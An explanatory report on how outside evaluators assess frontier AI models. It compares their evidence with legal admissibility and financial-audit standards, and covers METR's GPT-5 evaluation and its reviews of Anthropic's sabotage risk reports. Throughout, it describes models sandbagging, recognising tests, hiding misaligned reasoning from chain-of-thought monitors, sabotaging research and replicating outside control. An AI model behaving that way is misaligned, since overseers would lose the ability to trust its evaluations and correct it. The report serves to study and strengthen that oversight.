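# Third-Party Evidence in Frontier AI Evaluations: Admissibility, Reliance and Circularity

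## What an outside evaluator has to prove, and to whom

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, people outside the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier models") examine those models. An external evaluator may test a model directly or review the safety evidence its developer has collected. An auditor is an external evaluator who checks claims or practices against a stated standard and gives a conclusion that other people can act on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give more access than that, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

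Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. Engineers put the model in a simulated network and tell it to get in. Software records every message, action and tool output in a file called the transcript. A grader, which may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. After hundreds of attempts, the developer chooses which results and transcripts to share. An outside evaluator reads them, perhaps runs a few tests of its own, and writes that it found no evidence that the model can carry out such an attack unaided. Months later, a regulator, an insurer or a judge must decide whether to believe that statement.

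A model may behave differently in a simulated network than in a real one, and it may also change its behaviour if it recognises the test (evaluators call this evaluation awareness). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who fears that developers are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for some distant goal. He also thinks it is very hard to draw many conclusions from a test result about behaviour outside the test setting.

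Recording can also fail. Software may miss actions or keep the logs too briefly, and a model with enough access can alter them, a possibility that investigators of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had to consider. Grading can be flawed too. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, reports that replication often reveals subtle problems, including errors in the original implementation, surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and unnoticed biases in scoring methods. A reviewer may also doubt the test itself, because exercises in which a model hunts for a hidden string on a computer may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking networks.

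The developer also chooses which version of a model to have tested. It runs many versions at once, with different filters, instructions and tools, so an evaluator's conclusion can be true of the tested version but misleading about the version in use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, the mistake of taking a part for the whole. The evaluator may also run out of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such tests, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

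Few organisations do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests models for deception and hidden goals. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of frontier developers should run. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the Department of Commerce. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is AVERI's Miles Brundage, credits the two government bodies with finding safety issues that developers then addressed before release. Its co-authors include people from METR and Apollo Research, so the case for more auditing comes partly from those who might carry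 it out. NPR notes that METR has disclosed a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and gets partly free use of their products.

### Hidden, unverified and self-made evidence

Critics of evaluation reports tend to conflate three problems that need different remedies: evidence the evaluator cannot show, inputs the evaluator did not verify, and evidence the examined system produced.

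Readers cannot check a conclusion if the evaluator is unable to show them the evidence. The evaluator may have read every transcript, interviewed the staff and reached the right answer, while the public sees only a short, redacted summary. It helps if a second person, such as a regulator, an opposing expert or another evaluator, has the same access and is free to disagree.

Unverified inputs are a problem between the evaluator and the developer. If the developer tells the evaluator that the tested model is the one on sale, publishing that statement in full, with the name of the employee who made it, would leave it as unsupported as before. To verify it, the evaluator needs access to other evidence, such as deployment records or a technical comparison of the two models.

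Evidence about an AI system is circular if it is sound only when the system is already reliable. An evaluator can see every file, confirm that none is missing and publish them all, and still have this problem. If the files consist of the model's chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts) or the marks it gave its own work, the conclusion holds only if the model was candid and competent, which is the point at issue. To avoid circularity, the evaluator needs a record that the system could not write to, or a grader that does not share the system's faults.

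One report can have all of these problems. A useful test of any claim in it is to ask who could have contradicted it, and with what evidence.

### Admissibility, weight and reliance

Admissibility is whether a court or other tribunal may consider a piece of evidence at all. Weight is how much an admitted piece of evidence counts towards a conclusion. Courts have not always drawn the line between them in the same place. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge decides whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough to admit. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, explains that some lower courts had been treating defects in reliability as matters of weight. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must first show that the testimony is more likely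 than not reliable.

Reliance happens earlier, outside the courtroom, when an evaluator builds its own conclusion on an input it has not established. Nobody can avoid this altogether, and professional auditors have rules for it. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, requires a practitioner who uses an outside expert to evaluate that expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. It forbids wording that implies the expert has taken over some of the practitioner's responsibility. Auditors must also check the examined company's formal statements to them, called written representations, against the other evidence.

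A scientifically sound evaluation can still be weak evidence in court. A trial concerns one event, often involving one version of a model, which the developer may since have updated or withdrawn. The opposing side is entitled to challenge the method, which is hard to do if the method is confidential. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that a court cannot meaningfully judge an algorithm's reliability until it knows the design, the data and the validation procedure. A result that holds on average may also fail under the conditions a litigant would create. For example, some AI systems hide statistical marks, called watermarks, in the text they generate. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarking methods against US standards for expert and digital evidence. Paraphrasing that kept the meaning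 had a conditional removal rate of 100% for two methods and 98.3% for the third. A watermark detector might still be useful to a platform that wants a rough count of machine-written posts, but not to a prosecutor facing a defendant who could have paraphrased the text.

Courts also sometimes accept evidence that a scientist would find insufficient, which may be more worrying than the reverse. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, although the defendant could not examine how the software calculated it. The court accepted earlier validation studies as evidence of accuracy and required a written warning that no study had validated the score on Wisconsin's population, whereas a scientist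 would have wanted such a study before using the score on anyone.

The IAASB expressly excludes testimony in legal proceedings from its definition of an assurance engagement. An evaluator who wrote for the public and is then summoned to testify is starting a different job, which involves facing an opposing party.

### What an auditor may conclude

Financial auditors have long had to report on incomplete evidence, and their vocabulary is more exact than anything AI evaluators share. An unqualified opinion is the clean one. In PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the auditor gives it after an audit to the board's standards, on concluding that the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. Any other opinion is a modified one, and the choice among its forms turns on two judgements. Did the auditor find a material error, or fail to get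 enough evidence to know? And is the matter confined, or pervasive enough to affect the accounts as a whole? The international standard, which South Africa's audit regulator publishes as IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, combines the answers like this:

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion: fair "except for" the matter | Adverse opinion: not fair |
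| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter | Disclaimer: no opinion |

The forms are current: the Irish regulator's revision, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps the same three modified opinions.

The bottom row matters most for AI. It covers scope limitations, where the auditor could not examine something they needed to. Under IRBA's text, if management imposes a limitation after the work has begun and the auditor expects it to require a modified opinion, the auditor first asks management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor tells the company's governing body and looks for another way to get the same evidence. If there is none, the auditor qualifies the opinion where the possible effects are confined. Where they could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws, or disclaims an opinion if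 withdrawal is not possible. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the financial statements as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report.

American rules are stricter on the client's own restrictions. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client significantly limits the scope of the audit. It also requires any exception in the auditor's opinion to concern the possible effects on the accounts, not the limitation itself. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule. "Except that we did not see the training logs" would fail. "Except for any undisclosed training that the logs might have revealed" would pass, because the reader learns what may be wrong. The standard distinguishes a scope limitation from a narrow assignment, so an evaluator whose only task is to test hacking ability, and who gets everything needed for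 it, has no limitation to report.

Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite both of these standards as precedent, but the standards are milder. Under them, missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal, while an adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong. The difference is large for a reader, because a disclaimer leaves open whether anything is wrong.

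A conclusion also comes with a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the practitioner to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and state positively that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. In that case, the practitioner must also summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

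"We found no evidence that the model can carry out such an attack" is worded like a limited-assurance conclusion. It is very weak evidence unless the evaluator describes the search, and no common rule requires AI evaluators to do so. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to fill this gap. At the lowest level, a small team queries the model for a few weeks or months, at a roughly estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000, and largely accepts what the company tells it. Such an audit cannot detect intentional concealment, and they concede that some other fields would not call it an audit. They also describe it as the peak of current practice. An audit at the second level takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Only audits at the top two levels are designed to detect deliberate deception, and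 in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither level feasible yet.

### Why the evidence stays secret

Information can be called confidential for reasons that carry very different legal weight. A trade secret is valuable because competitors lack it. The law protects it against theft, but a judge in litigation can still order its disclosure under a protective order, which lets named people see the material under restrictions. A non-disclosure agreement has even less legal force, since it binds only those who signed it and generally does not override a court's demand for evidence. In practice, though, it may deter an evaluator more than any statute, because an evaluator who breaks it can expect no access to the next model.

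The law protects personal data, such as users' conversations with a chatbot, and the developer cannot waive that protection for its users, though removing names or drawing a sample often avoids the problem. Hazardous technical detail is a less clearly defined category. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such detail often stays private only because somebody judges that publishing it would be dangerous, and outsiders can hardly test that judgement without reading the material. Export controls can also legally restrict what foreign nationals may see.

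Classified information is the most restricted case. The state decides who may read it, disclosure can be a crime, and neither the developer nor the evaluator can authorize publication. The information may also be withheld from the developer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessors for classified subjects because developers may lack the data or expertise themselves.

If an evaluation report attributes a gap to "confidentiality", the reader therefore still needs to know whether a judge could close the gap or only a government could. Even if a judge could, the person seeking the information may not get it. Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in disputes over AI evidence, in which the company asks the other side to show why it needs access, and the other side cannot do so without the information it is requesting. They call the result the privatization of proof. They suggest treating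 forms of access as partly interchangeable, so that a court that will not open a model's internals might instead grant user logs, the right to query the model and enough computing power to learn much the same thing.

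## GPT-5 in 2025: relying on the developer's answers

On 7 August 2025, METR published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, which assessed whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. OpenAI summarised the work in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added. According to the card, METR spent three weeks on gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in the GPT-5 product, and could read its chain of thought in some tests. METR also asked OpenAI how it had trained the model and what its staff already knew, and used the answers as evidence.

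METR reached four tentative conclusions. It thought gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its capabilities or sabotage the development of later AI. It thought the model was unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring and defending the resources needed to run independently of humans. Finally, METR expected these conclusions to hold through some further development, up to about the size of the step from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to gpt-5-thinking.

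### What METR measured

The main test result was a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model a large set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing contractors. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. For gpt-5-thinking, the 2025 figure was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. The figure for o3 was 1.5 hours, and the increase was in line with the long-term trend.

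In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes in METR's earlier table to 214 minutes, with a new interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The new estimate is 55% higher, though it lies inside the old interval. METR's conclusions had a wide enough margin to hold despite this change, because in November 2025 it still considered a horizon of 20 hours too short for the dangers it was assessing.

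If the model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, METR may have given it poor tools, or the model may have failed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR's conclusions were about what the model could not do, so they depended on the failures reflecting a real lack of skill.

METR had some evidence that the test results reflected the model's real abilities. gpt-5-thinking never completed at least seven of the tasks, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits. METR also ran a monitor, built on OpenAI's o4-mini model, over 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, people who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named METR's "Fix Embedding"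 task, though in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. It argued that doing so consistently and undetected would have required an unlikely jump in the model's abilities, in its opportunities to act, or in how far its written reasoning departed from its real reasoning. Whether such a jump had occurred depended partly on how OpenAI had trained the model, which METR could not learn by running more tests.

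### The assurance checklist

METR called its questions to OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The system card pairs three assumptions that METR considered important with summarised examples of OpenAI's answers. The last column of this table adds the inference each answer supports.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI answered, in summary | What follows if the answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress the relevant capabilities | The failures do not come from skills that OpenAI had masked and someone could restore |
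| (same assumption) | There was no direct training pressure to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning in the chain of thought | If a monitor finds no sandbagging in the chain of thought, that is evidence of its absence |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the ability to sandbag or to sabotage research | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute | The model is probably not hiding a large amount of ability, which would have put its scores below the trend |
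| (same assumption) | There was no particular reason to expect the chain of thought to be harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR can apply what it learned from monitoring earlier models |
| METR's results agree with the evidence OpenAI has | OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict the core results | METR did not miss a danger that OpenAI had already seen |
| (same assumption) | OpenAI knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improve performance | The time horizon is not far below what OpenAI's own staff could get from the model |

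Some of these answers are narrower than they look. "Direct" training pressure excludes indirect pressure, which could arise in at least two ways. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that training a model on its final outputs can also change how it writes its chain of thought, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits of concealment. The answers about what OpenAI "knew" are also limited, because they could be true even if OpenAI had not investigated.

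Readers have only the summaries. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted further details of the checklist and its specific language. It also removed some longer extracts from the chain of thought and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, shows how much the wording of a developer's answers can matter. It includes a fuller table of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI had previously denied knowing of any internal tools that would drastically improve performance. It now said that it had shared any such tools with METR, which is compatible with such tools existing. The published answer about monitoring refers to GPT-5's chain of thought, although the table is about the newer model. This may be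 a copying error or a deliberate statement about the whole family of models, and a reader with only the summary cannot tell which.

The November table also includes OpenAI's answers to new questions. OpenAI told METR that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Both answers support the inference that the model had no easy opportunity to sabotage the evidence. Another new row concerns METR's forecast for the following six months. METR calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, but settled on a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours. The table does not give OpenAI's answer on the assumptions behind that ceiling and records only that OpenAI shared confidential information.

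Below the table, METR stated that it had not independently verified any of these answers and was assuming they were true. OpenAI's summary of the August evaluation describes METR as requesting and reviewing the background information but does not mention verification. In November, METR had hardly any time to verify the answers. It sent the checklist on the 5th, received answers to its most critical parts on the 10th, and gave OpenAI a draft report on the 14th.

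### OpenAI's right to review and approve

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists METR's GPT-5 report among the works published after such a review. In its illustrative excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract itself.

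METR described the November review more narrowly, saying it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Sato made a similar point about the GPT-5 report. A review for "factual accuracy" also gives a developer more room to object than a review for trade secrets, because the developer can present many disagreements about risk as disagreements about fact.

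Payment was a smaller concern. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, but METR accepts none for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The restrictions affect the two kinds of evidence differently. Once a model is on sale, METR can freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now has. Other people can dispute the time horizon by running their own tests on the model, and METR revised the figure within six months. Outsiders cannot dispute the checklist this way, because the facts it covers remain inside OpenAI.

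### How a financial auditor would treat the answers

Financial auditors judge evidence by its sufficiency, or quantity, and its appropriateness, or quality, which means its relevance to the question and its reliability given its source. The international standard ISA 500 and the PCAOB's AS 1105 both define the terms this way, and more evidence does not necessarily make up for poor evidence. OpenAI's answers were highly relevant but less reliable, because they came from the company under examination. Six answers from one source are also weaker evidence than six independent observations.

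The closest thing to the checklist in a financial audit is the written representation. Under XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, the New Zealand text of the international standard, written representations are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountancy institute, describes them in its guide *Written representations in an ISA audit* as support for the auditor's other evidence.

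The rule exists because a representation comes from the same source as the claim it is meant to support. Suppose a finance director has forgotten a loan. The accounts omit it, and the director signs, in good faith, a letter telling the auditor that the accounts include every loan. The director would sign the same letter if the loan did not exist. Requiring the letter may deter a director who knows about the loan and is unwilling to sign a lie, but it gives almost no protection against an honest mistake. A letter from the bank would protect the auditor whether the omission was deliberate or accidental, because the bank has its own records. METR had this kind of independent evidence for what the model did in METR's tests, but not for how OpenAI had trained it.

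If other evidence contradicts a management representation, ISA 580 requires the auditor to perform further procedures to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the auditor must reconsider management's competence, integrity and diligence, and decide how this affects the reliability of its other statements. Under the PCAOB's AS 2805, the auditor should likewise investigate the contradiction and consider whether relying on management's statements about other matters is still justified.

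Auditors apply the strictest rule to representations about management's own responsibilities, which include giving the auditor all relevant information. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, in the 2010 British and Irish text, explains that if these representations are missing or unreliable, the possible effects are not confined to any one item in the accounts, so the auditor must disclaim an opinion. OpenAI's November statement that it had shared every powerful technique with METR is a similar representation. If METR had reason to doubt that statement, it could not limit its reservations to one test, because it would not know which tests were affected.

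OpenAI's researchers resemble what auditing calls "management's experts", specialists who work for the client. ISA 500 requires the auditor to evaluate such experts' work before using it as evidence. When the auditor chooses the expert, such as a valuer or engineer, ISA 620 sets the same tests as ISAE 3000 and also requires the auditor to judge whether the expert's work is adequate. OpenAI's staff would easily pass the test of competence, since nobody knows more about how they trained the model. Their objectivity is harder to establish, because METR did not choose them and they were answering questions about their employer's product.

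### If one answer were false

Suppose OpenAI was wrong that there had been no direct training pressure on the chain of thought. It has since found an error of this kind in later models. In reinforcement learning, graders score a model's work, and those scores determine its rewards. Redwood Research recounts that OpenAI built a system to scan its past training runs and discovered that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought of the model they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the runs. The review does not show that this happened to the GPT-5 model of 2025, so what follows is hypothetical.

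If a grader reads "I will fail this task on purpose" and gives a low score, the model may learn either to stop failing on purpose or to stop writing about it. In the second case, METR's monitor would have found nothing in the 789 runs whether or not the model was sandbagging. The conclusion that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to mislead researchers would then lose most of its direct support. METR could still argue that current models could not fake the results consistently, but it would no longer have the reassurance of the chain of thought.

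The tasks that the model completed would still count, because hidden reasoning does not change whether a program works. The time horizon would therefore remain a measure of the performance METR saw, but it would be less convincing as an upper limit on what the model could do.

The conclusions about research speed and rogue replication would be weaker but would probably survive. They would be overturned only if the model had hidden a great deal of ability, because METR thought the measured level far too low for either danger. In November, after the release, METR observed that AI agents, including GPT-5, generally do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks. This supports the conclusions without depending on the checklist, although METR did not have this evidence for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's statement that the scores fitted the trend in computing power would help too, but an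 auditor who had just found one answer false would want to see the figures behind it.

METR's expectation that its conclusions would hold through further development would be weakened more. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model could inherit the habit of concealment and be better at it.

Redwood Research's reviewer thought OpenAI's follow-up investigation of the real incident removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. He thought there was a roughly 3% chance that the training had led the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or similar things in the chain of thought. A false answer on the checklist would be a reason to reopen METR's conclusions, but most of them might well stand after an investigation.

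The same review describes three ways to treat evidence a company has not shared: assume it supports the company, leave it out, or assume the company selected its facts to persuade. METR's stated policy in November was close to the first. If a reader leaves out OpenAI's answers, the tests still provide reasonable support for the conclusions about research speed and replication, but much less for the conclusion about deception. A reader who takes the third approach can rely on little more than what the model visibly did.

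### What the checklist adds

METR regards the checklist as an advance. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with increasing METR's confidence that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. OpenAI's system card also reports METR's view that the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. An evaluator who reads a low score as a sign of low ability already assumes that nobody suppressed the ability and that no better tools exist. With the checklist, METR has to write down those assumptions, and someone at OpenAI has to answer for each one.

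It also creates a dated record of the developer's answers. When OpenAI learned that graders had read the chain of thought, an evaluator with an earlier answer about this would have known which conclusion to revisit. A court might also be able to use the record, because one of OpenAI's contract excerpts allows disclosures required by law or court order if the recipient tries to limit them or obtain a protective order.

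The public is much less able to hold OpenAI to its answers. The exact wording is confidential, and the published tables attribute the answers to OpenAI without naming an employee who attests to them. Neither METR nor OpenAI has described any penalty for a false answer. By contrast, US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 13b2-2 forbids the officers and directors of a public company from making materially false statements to its auditor. METR can decline to work with OpenAI again, but it would lose its early access.

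The evaluation also came late. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can do damage before release, either inside the company or after a theft. Evaluators are also still not generally expected to disclose which of the developer's answers they relied on. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the claim they tested, the system, the budget and their checks on validity, but its list does not include statements they accepted from the developer.

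The checklist is clearly better than leaving the assumptions unstated, but an evaluation that depends on it still largely accepts the company's account, as in the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR (2026) was more explicit about what this leaves unverified in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that developers need to ensure that training is not simply teaching models to evade monitoring better. It considered this impossible to validate in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

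## METR's risk reviews: public conclusions from confidential company evidence

For GPT-5, METR ran its own tests and asked OpenAI about what testing could not determine. Two weeks after publishing that evaluation, METR began reviewing an argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that two of its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR read the full argument, including passages that Anthropic would remove before publication, and published a criticism of it. It has since reviewed two more Anthropic reports on the same subject. In early 2026, METR also gathered evidence from four companies and wrote the argument itself.

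When METR reviews a company's argument, readers can weigh that argument against METR's objections, but the company has chosen the questions and most of the evidence. When METR writes the argument itself, it chooses the questions, but readers have only METR's account of what it found.

### The Summer 2025 sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. "Sabotage" here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, based on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex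 tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next. The report also considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and argued that each added little risk.

METR had access to much more than the public text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also saw a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and Anthropic allowed it to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

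METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had sent OpenAI. This time the public can read all ten of METR's assumptions word for word, but not Anthropic's answers. To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because employees who have not seen the company's answers cannot simply repeat them.

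A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Nobody has suggested that the first answer was a lie, but METR's question exposed the mistake only because Anthropic was willing to search its own records and report an unwelcome result. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models, although METR considered those estimates important to its own view of what Opus 4 could do.

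METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but disagreed with it, mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic thought a model with bad aims would very probably have shown some sign of them in its written reasoning or behaviour. METR thought the model might keep quiet about such aims without any written plan, either naturally or because reinforcement learning had taught it to, and might recognise a test just as easily. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on those limits, and Anthropic would need a better argument for a more capable model.

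### Opus 4.6 and the private answers

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed Anthropic's report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but with larger reservations. It marked itself "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and thought Anthropic had not studied how much this affected the results.

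METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them, so in the final results none of the 16 believed it could happen. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured the five.

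METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have made that observation without confidential access, but it would not have been available to a reviewer deciding whether the model should be released.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the text it received on 11 February and one of Anthropic's 3 March revision. In the second version, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones in response to Anthropic's changes. In 2025 it had published only the final review, after the number of significant objections had fallen from six to three. Publishing both versions lets readers see what METR's criticism changed in the argument.

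Some of the most useful exchanges do not appear in Anthropic's report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and labelled the objections that it withdrew or softened because of a private answer. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training exercises that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, and that a basic human review had found those no more worrying than the rest. This and other details about the scans persuaded METR to reduce a significant objection to a minor one.

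Anthropic had reported that, when instructed to, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer to METR, the company said that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

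### Redactions, omissions and vetoes

METR asked the same four questions about Anthropic's redactions in both reviews: what kind of material the company had removed, whether its stated reason was right, whether its interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in the material, and whether the removed text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

In 2025 METR found the redactions justified on balance. Only two were relevant to its assessment: the estimates of computing power and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had withheld there. METR assessed five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. METR also thought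 Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

These comments are useful, and no outsider could have made them, but they apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into its report and then removed. METR did not review whether the report should have included the facts that Anthropic gave in private correspondence. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no mark on the page, and readers know about the failed scans only because METR mentioned them.

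Anthropic also had power over METR's own text, and this is a separate matter from the redactions in Anthropic's reports:

| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 report | Review before publication, with an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report | Redaction, plus a general right to veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the model differed from Opus 4.5 |
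| Misalignment section of the August 2026 report | Redaction of any part, plus a right to veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its feedback |

An unused veto may still influence what a reviewer writes. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic let METR announce that the review was under way, so the public would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. METR said then that it wanted to move towards publication reviews that covered only redactions, but Anthropic still had a veto over the review METR published in October.

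That October review concerned a report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) arranges its argument under eight claims and lists METR's main worry from March, that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, among the argument's limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a plain case of circular evidence.

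METR's reviewers had much less material this time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and the three reviewers did not have that access. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

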